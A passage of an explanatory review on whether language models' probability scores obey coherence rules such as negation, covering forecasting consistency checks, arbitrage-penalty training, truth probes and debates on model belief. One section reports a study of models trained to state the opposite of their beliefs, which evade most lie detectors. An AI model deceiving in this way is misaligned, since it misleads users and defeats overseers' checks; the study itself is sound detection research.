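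Adding related claims doesn't always help. On the science texts, splitting statements into parts gave only 67.9 percent when used alone, and writing supporting or contradicting premises gave 70.2 percent, both worse than the plain query. Corrected versions, which of the three are closest to the rival answers that DINCO generates, gave 77.4 percent when used alone.

### More consistent forecasts are not always more accurate

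If inconsistent forecasters also tended to be inaccurate, negation tests could identify bad forecasters before anyone knew the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues tested for this link by comparing violations with Brier scores across a range of models, leaving out any that did worse than answering 50 percent every time. They used ten consistency checks on questions taken from prediction markets or written from news articles.

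Larger violations of the negation check went with worse forecasts on the market questions (correlation 0.60) but better forecasts on the news questions (−0.36). A model's error rate on college-level exam questions correlated with its forecasting error at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so it was about as informative as the negation check on the first set and more reliable on the second. The product rule was the best check, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. Any such correlation arises partly because stronger models tend to be better at both tasks.

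A correlation between models also doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. To test that, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which writes related questions, collects a forecast for each, and replaces the original forecast with the one from the betting repair. A single round doesn't guarantee consistency, because when a user asks the negated question directly, the program compares that forecast with the forecast for a double negation, which may differ from the original forecast. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure up to four times, applying it to forecasts it had already repaired.

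The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions. Violations are on the logarithmic scale, and lower numbers are better in every row.

| | No repair | Negation, one round | Negation, four rounds | Paraphrase, four rounds | Total probability, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Product-rule violation | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
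| Average over ten checks | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Negation repair nearly eliminated negation violations, but it more than doubled violations of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. This doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, because the Brier score here leaves out the negated questions.

Repairs based on paraphrases or on the law of total probability slightly improved accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues do not consider the gains reliable. These repairs may have helped by averaging several estimates of the same quantity. Forecasts for the negated questions, however, may have been less accurate than those for the original questions.

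Repairing against all ten rules at once might avoid the damage to other rules, but it would take 49 model calls per question. Each round multiplies the number of calls, so four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

### Training on logical constraints

Training a model to be consistent avoids these extra calls. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained Llama 2 models on known facts and logical rules. Before this training, even the largest Llama 2 model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and whether it is not one.

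Their loss function, called the semantic loss, treats the model's scores as independent probabilities and penalizes a low probability that a rule holds. For a negation pair, the rule is that exactly one of the two claims is true, and the loss is

−log(s(1 − n) + (1 − s)n).

The expression inside the logarithm is the one Richardson and colleagues used for pairs of continuations. The loss rewards certainty as well as consistency. It is zero only when one score is 1 and the other is 0, so a model that gives 0.5 to both claims is coherent but has a loss of 0.69. An incoherent pair can have a lower loss than a coherent one. Scores of 0.95 and 0.30 have a loss of 0.39, while scores of 0.60 and 0.40 have a loss of 0.65.

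This is reasonable for settled facts, such as whether a daffodil is a flower, but it would teach a forecaster to be overconfident. The implication rule has a different weakness. Its loss is −log(1 − a(1 − b)), where a is the score of the first claim and b is the score of the claim it implies. This loss is zero if a model answers "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, so the known facts have to rule out both.

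Calanzone and colleagues report that the gains carried over to facts outside the training set, especially facts similar to those in it. For example, a model that learns an albatross can fly because it is a bird should infer the same about a cockerel. They also tested models on rules not used in training, and found that one training objective could improve several kinds of consistency. Their models outperformed methods that need an external solver for every answer.

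The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) credits the albatross example to Ghosh and colleagues' work on fact-checking. It also cites that work for a verdict-based definition of negation consistency, which requires a model to accept exactly one of a claim and its negation. Like the same-side rate, this standard ignores the size of the error, so a model can improve on it without its credences becoming more coherent.

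### Penalizing sure losses

A penalty based on arbitrage profit avoids this problem because it is zero for every coherent set of scores, including uncertain ones. Andrews proposes using it in training, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and suggests having a second model search for questions that expose incoherence. Andrews reports no training experiments, but Dragonevskiy ran several.

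Dragonevskiy also gives a reason ordinary training may leave a model incoherent. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. Of all the text in one style, the first author wrote 60 percent, and of all the text in another style, 40 percent. A perfect predictor gives the claim 0.6 in the first style and 0.4 in the second. Both are correct predictions of what the author will write. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim, and a bettor could buy a ticket on the claim at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6. Training on more text of the same kind would not remove the gap.

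The main experiment jointly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions, avoid arbitrage profit, and keep its scores close to the truth for claims with known answers. The profit on a negation pair is |s + n − 1|/2. A second penalty compared scores for the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The table gives results for new questions, averaged over ten training runs per method.

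| | Before training | Factual questions only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation pairs | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 |

The known answers account for part of the improvement on negation, since they teach the model to score a true claim near 1 and its negation near 0. Training on them without the arbitrage penalty reduced the profit on negation pairs to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats.

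Transfer to rules the penalty did not cover was uneven. All ten runs improved on transitivity, but in an earlier experiment with four runs, incoherence about claims joined by "and" did not fall by more than the noise.

The gains also carried over to a new wording of negation. When the prompts for a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, used "it is false that" instead of the trained "it is not the case that", the profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 without the penalty. With the trained wording, the profit was less than 0.00001, so some of the learning was specific to that wording. All the test questions came from templates, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to ordinary text.

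### Coherent but wrong or uninformative

A model can avoid the penalty in all such training without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50 percent passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks. A model whose beliefs are false but consistent can also avoid the penalty. In Dragonevskiy's example, no bettor using logic alone can exploit someone who coherently believes the Earth is flat.

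Both failures occurred in the earlier experiment, which used the arbitrage penalty without keeping scores close to known answers. The profit on negation pairs fell to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model's accuracy on questions that required chaining comparisons dropped to chance. Some of the failed models scored every claim near 0.5, and others gave extreme scores that were consistent with each other but not with the facts.

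The objection rules out coherence as the only training goal, and Andrews likewise presents the penalty as a supplement to other training signals. The objection is much weaker against combining coherence with known answers. With that combination, eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Accuracy on facts was slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the difference is within the noise.

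The larger Qwen2.5-7B was harder to train. Its profit on negation pairs fell to zero, but one of four runs ended with only 51 percent accuracy on facts. Halving the weight of the arbitrage penalty, or giving the known answers more weight, prevented this in four further runs. Even before training, the model scored nearly every claim close to 0 or 1, including claims about invented people and objects. Its low average incoherence was therefore at least partly due to this saturation.

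## What passing or failing shows about belief

If a model's scores for a claim and its negation sum to 1.3, it is tempting to conclude that the model has no real degrees of belief. The argument for this has three premises:

1. If the model has credences in the two claims, those credences are coherent.
2. The scores accurately report the credences.
3. The scores are incoherent.

These premises imply that the model has no credences in the two claims, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise. A careful experimenter can establish that the scores are incoherent by ruling out noise and inexact negations. But the scores can be incoherent either because the credences are or because the readout distorts them. Matta and colleagues therefore hold that a violation shows only that the model lacks coherent beliefs, the readout is unfaithful, or both.

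Human judgments give us reason to doubt that credences must be coherent. The people who judged Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning each state gave incoherent probabilities, but we don't conclude from this that they had no opinion about who would win.

Results from Qwen3.8-27B give reason to doubt that a model's scores measure its credences. The model's first-token scores for a claim and its negation sum to less than one on average, while its written probabilities for the same pairs sum to more than one. If the model has a single credence in each claim, at least one of these readouts is wrong. The comparison cannot show which, and both may be. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the readout. Asking for a number may also change the model's credence, though a credence that depends on the answer format is hardly a stable opinion about the claim.

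Matta and colleagues blame a model's beliefs when its scores stay steady under paraphrase but still break the sum rules. This test cannot settle whether the beliefs are at fault for any of their three readouts. The first-token and written scores were steady mainly because they were saturated. The third readout, the share of sampled answers that agree, changed by 0.163 on average when the question was paraphrased. They still describe that readout's violations as failures of the model itself, which their own rule does not support.

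That readout also depends on a model giving each answer in proportion to its confidence in that answer. A person who is 70 percent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say "Canberra" all 16 times if asked 16 times. Matta and colleagues themselves say that a rational agent always gives the answer it considers most probable, so even a perfectly coherent agent's answer frequencies need not equal its credences.

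### Whether separate queries supply different evidence

Suppose a model gives 60 percent to "She was born in 1980" and, in another session, 60 percent to "She was born in 1990". Both statements can't be true, yet their probabilities total 120 percent. A defender of the model could reply that being asked about a year is itself evidence for that year. The two probabilities would then be conditional on different evidence, and the axioms of probability don't require such probabilities to total 100 percent or less.

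Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model can base its response on anything a prompt includes or leaves out, so no prompt can avoid this problem. They note that experiments on people have the same difficulty. Economists have suggested that people who answer a question differently when it is framed differently may be learning something from the framing.

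The strength of this reply depends on how much evidence a question would have to provide. Suppose 1980 and 1990 are the only possible years and start out equally likely. For a question naming either year to raise its probability to 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, a questioner has to be only 1.5 times as likely to name a year when it is right as when it is wrong. With ten equally likely years, the factor is 13.5. Raising each of the ten to 0.99 would take a factor of 891, and no finite factor could justify the 100 percent that GPT-4.1 gave to each of eight different lengths for one official's term. So the reply can justify totals modestly above 100 percent, but not the very large ones.

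Matta and colleagues answer a related objection, that probabilities from separate prompts need not be consistent with each other. They argue that if you ask someone in one conversation whether it will rain, and in another whether it will rain and be cold, the answers must still follow the rules of probability. That is right, but their example assumes that the questions carry no information about the weather, so it does not address the view that they do.

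Putting all the questions in one request is a more direct test because the model then has the same evidence for every answer. When Li and colleagues did this with Jev, its average violation on negation pairs stayed the same. This result counts against the reply only if Jev uses the whole request to answer each question, but it may process the questions separately.

The reply is also harder to defend when totals fall below one. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token scores for three exhaustive labels sum to 0.71, so for the reply to hold, naming a label would have to be evidence against it. That is plausible, because people often ask about things they doubt. But the same questions produced a total of about 1.03 when the model wrote out its probabilities instead.

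An experimenter could test the different-evidence reply by stating in every prompt that someone will ask about each possible year, whichever is right. Naming a year would then give no evidence about which year is right, so a coherent model's probabilities for the years should add up to one or less. If they still added up to more than one, the reply would be much less plausible.

Even if the reply succeeds, the scores can't be used as they stand to judge how likely 1980 is, because asking about 1980 raises its score.

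### Why passing is not enough

A program that gives 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every denial passes Li and colleagues' checks without reading the items. It is also calibrated, because exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so a third of the statements it scores at 1/3 are true, as are two thirds of those it scores at 2/3. Coherence and calibration together therefore do not show that a score contains any information about the item. Accuracy is better evidence that it does. The highest-scoring label matched the reference answer on 63.8 percent of items for Jev and 56.3 percent for Qwen's first-token scores, while random guessing would match on a third.

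Even if a model's scores are informative and coherent, they might not reflect its beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to guide choices, so *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities a model reports with the decisions it makes. The model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease in one session, and in another it chooses a diagnosis for the same patient or abstains.

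Suppose the model reports a 0.3 probability of disease for each patient in a group. If 0.3 is its real credence, it should diagnose the disease equally often in the patients who have it and those who don't. If it diagnoses the disease more often in the patients who have it, it must have used information that its reported probability left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that the reported probabilities then cannot be the credences of a rational decision maker, whatever it values and even if it is averse to risk.

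The proof's converse doesn't hold. A program that reports random probabilities and makes random choices also passes, because neither its reports nor its choices depend on the patient.

### Searching for beliefs with the negation rule

Some researchers have used the negation rule to look for beliefs inside a model instead of testing its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It uses a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text) and returns a score from 0 to 1.

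The method works as follows:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for both texts.
2. Subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from just detecting which word comes last.
3. Train the probe to give the two texts scores p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize the average of (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

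The first term of this loss penalizes pairs of scores that do not sum to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by scoring everything at 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither score is near 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.1525 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
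| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An incoherent pair of probabilities can score better than a coherent but uncertain one, as with the semantic loss for training models. The probe is therefore better suited to finding yes-or-no verdicts than to measuring degrees of belief. It averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get its final answer, as the averaging repair does for a negation pair.

The probe was often right even though it was trained without correct answers. Across ten datasets and five models, its average accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for their preference for one answer word. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's stayed above 82 percent. Burns and colleagues read this as a sign that the probe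 can find what a model knows even when its output is wrong. They add that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's drop may have come from confusion caused by the added text rather than from the wrong answers in it.

Levinstein and Herrmann object that features other than truth also satisfy the negation rule. For example, most people would accept exactly one of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and its negation, so a probe that detects popular opinion could have a loss near zero while being wrong about every common misconception. Any way of marking one side of each pair as true gives a loss near zero, and 600 pairs can be marked in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways. The probe can find only the markings that correspond to a direction in the activations, but truth may not be the only one that does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also warns that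 the most prominent feature remaining after the subtraction may not be the knowledge the experimenter wants.

Swapping the two scores in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so a low loss doesn't show whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their probes under both interpretations and kept the higher figure, which requires the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose between the interpretations without those answers, using claims joined by "and".

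Probes trained on correct answers can also fail on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements that were almost all affirmative. The probes classified 81 to 83 percent of a set of scientific statements correctly but only 37 to 41 percent of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. *Truth is Universal* presents a later classifier designed to overcome this failure and reports 94 percent accuracy on simple true and false statements.

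*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) holds that a probe whose truth judgments are incoherent has failed to reveal a belief. If so, coherence is a reasonable minimum standard for a probe, although Levinstein and Herrmann's objection shows that it is not sufficient.

Newer methods still have trouble when a model says something it doesn't believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, whose written reasoning confirmed the mismatch. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well (balanced accuracy 0.82), partly because the experimenters had selected models whose beliefs showed in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims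 about what a model believes.

### Scores that sum to one by construction

A test result is evidence for coherent credences only if it is more likely when the model has them than when it does not. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(pass, given coherent credences) / P(pass, given no coherent credences).

If the software divides the scores by their total, they sum to one with probability 1 whether or not the model has beliefs. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the result is no evidence either way. The same is true of any other scores that must sum to one, such as the shares of sampled answers.

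Passing a check with separate queries is some evidence of belief, because a program with random logits would usually fail. The evidence is weaker if training rewarded the model for passing the same check. In that case, success on a rule or wording not used in training is more informative, as is success on questions the model cannot answer by calculation.

### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

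Calling a model incoherent is a criticism only if it ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024, revised November 2025) distinguish irrational from arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because standards of rationality do not apply to it.

On one view, a model trained only to predict text is generally arational. A belief is defective if it is false, but the model's internal states are defective only if they make it predict text badly. Because the training text is full of contradictions, a model that learns it well may rightly give both a claim and its negation a probability above one half.

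Hofweber and colleagues argue that training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's internal states the function of being true, and that standards of rationality then apply to the model. Its states could also acquire this function from perception or from text that developers chose for its truth. They acknowledge that human feedback rewards what the raters believe, which may not be true.

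One defense of coherence for models that aim at truth uses a version of the philosopher James Joyce's 1998 accuracy theorem. An agent that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent, because incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate.

They also propose defining a model's credence in p as the total probability of all the ways it could assent to "Is it the case that p?", divided by the combined probability of assenting and dissenting. If we count only "yes" and "no", this is the familiar P(True) ratio.

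The definition affects both disputed premises. Under it, the score is the credence, at least approximately, so any readout errors must be small. But the definition does not require a model's dissent from a claim to match its assent to the claim's negation. Hofweber and colleagues treat that match as a norm of rationality, not as part of what a credence is. If they are right, Qwen3.8-27B's first-token scores show that its credences are incoherent, not that it has none.

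The definition covers only what a model's answers reveal, and Hofweber and colleagues say it would not work for a model that lies. It also assigns a score to any text predictor, including those they think lack beliefs, so a well-defined score is not evidence that a model has a belief.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models are generally making literal claims about mental states that help explain the models' behaviour. They think such states plausibly exist, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether statements are true, so the activations contain information about truth, but the model need not hold that information as beliefs, let alone as degrees of belief.

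They also reject the formula that Hofweber and colleagues adopt, even when it counts every way of saying "yes" and "no". A model can also answer "probably", "perhaps" or "unsure", and these words express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do. If "yes" has a probability of 70 percent and "probably" has 12 percent, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence. Hofweber and colleagues would leave such words out. They analyse "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's confidence, and count only the assertion. This works for "quite sure" but not for "probably", because "probably p" does not plainly assert p.

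Keeling and Street raise a further problem about temperature, a setting by which the software divides every logit before it computes the probabilities. High temperatures make the probabilities more even, and low ones make them more extreme. A negation pair that sums to one does so at every temperature, because the gaps between the logits for "true" and "false" are equal and opposite. This isn't so for three exclusive and exhaustive claims:

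| Temperature | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.16, 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.33 | 1.23 |

The same model therefore passes or fails depending on the temperature, which the user controls. Keeling and Street suggest that it is not arbitrary to choose the temperature used in training, usually 1. That deals with temperature, but not with their objection that two wordings of a question can give different probabilities and nothing makes either wording the right one.

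Much of the disagreement is about what a credence is. Hofweber and colleagues propose that it is a pattern in a model's answers, in which case coherence tests measure it directly. Keeling and Street assume that it is an internal state that causes the answers. In that case, the tests measure it only if the method used to read it is reliable, and Keeling and Street doubt that any current method is.

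Hofweber and colleagues add that it is hard to tell why a model fails. A model trained on contradictory text and then rewarded for truth is trained toward two conflicting goals, and its incoherence could come from learning the text well. They propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence the experimenter controls. In similar experiments, the models' probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the training text was.

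### What violations predict

Coherence tests might still identify unreliable answers, whatever they show about belief. Matta and colleagues argue that the tests matter for this purpose because calibration provides too little information. They point out that a calibrated model is badly calibrated on the questions it gets wrong, since any confidence in a wrong answer is too high. This is true but an unfair criticism, because nobody can pick out those questions in advance. Their argument is better for groups of questions that a user can identify, such as those on one topic.

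They also hold that scores have to be coherent to be useful, but their results do not support this. Agreement among samples violated coherence on two-step questions, yet it was their most useful readout on single-step questions. There it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for written probabilities and 59.6 percent for first-token scores.

The paper's abstract states that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but in its experiments, violations sometimes fell and sometimes rose as calibration improved. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average violation of the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144. For a Llama 3.1 70B model, further training on human preferences reduced the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but made product-rule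 violations 15 percent worse.

Among forecasting models, larger negation violations went with worse forecasts on one set of questions and better forecasts on another. *Latent Coherence* found a more regular link by comparing answers within each of seven frontier models. In one item, sources of differing reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. Separate calls ask for the probability of closure, the probability that a certain source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together as follows:

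0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The study compared each model's direct answer with the figure its other answers imply. In every model, larger gaps between the two were associated with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log-odds, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1.

Part of this link is automatic, because a direct answer and an implied figure that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The correlations also use only one wording of each question, so they include random variation as well as incoherence that persists across wordings. The four models with clearly persistent incoherence were not always the least accurate. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had similar amounts of persistent incoherence (0.28 and 0.27), but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and DeepSeek's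 was 0.37, the second lowest of the seven models.

A large gap between the direct answer and the implied figure is a useful warning because anyone can compute it without knowing the truth, but it doesn't show which of the two to trust. When the gap was large, the implied figure was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini but only 28 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. A small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the direct answers in that group had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41.
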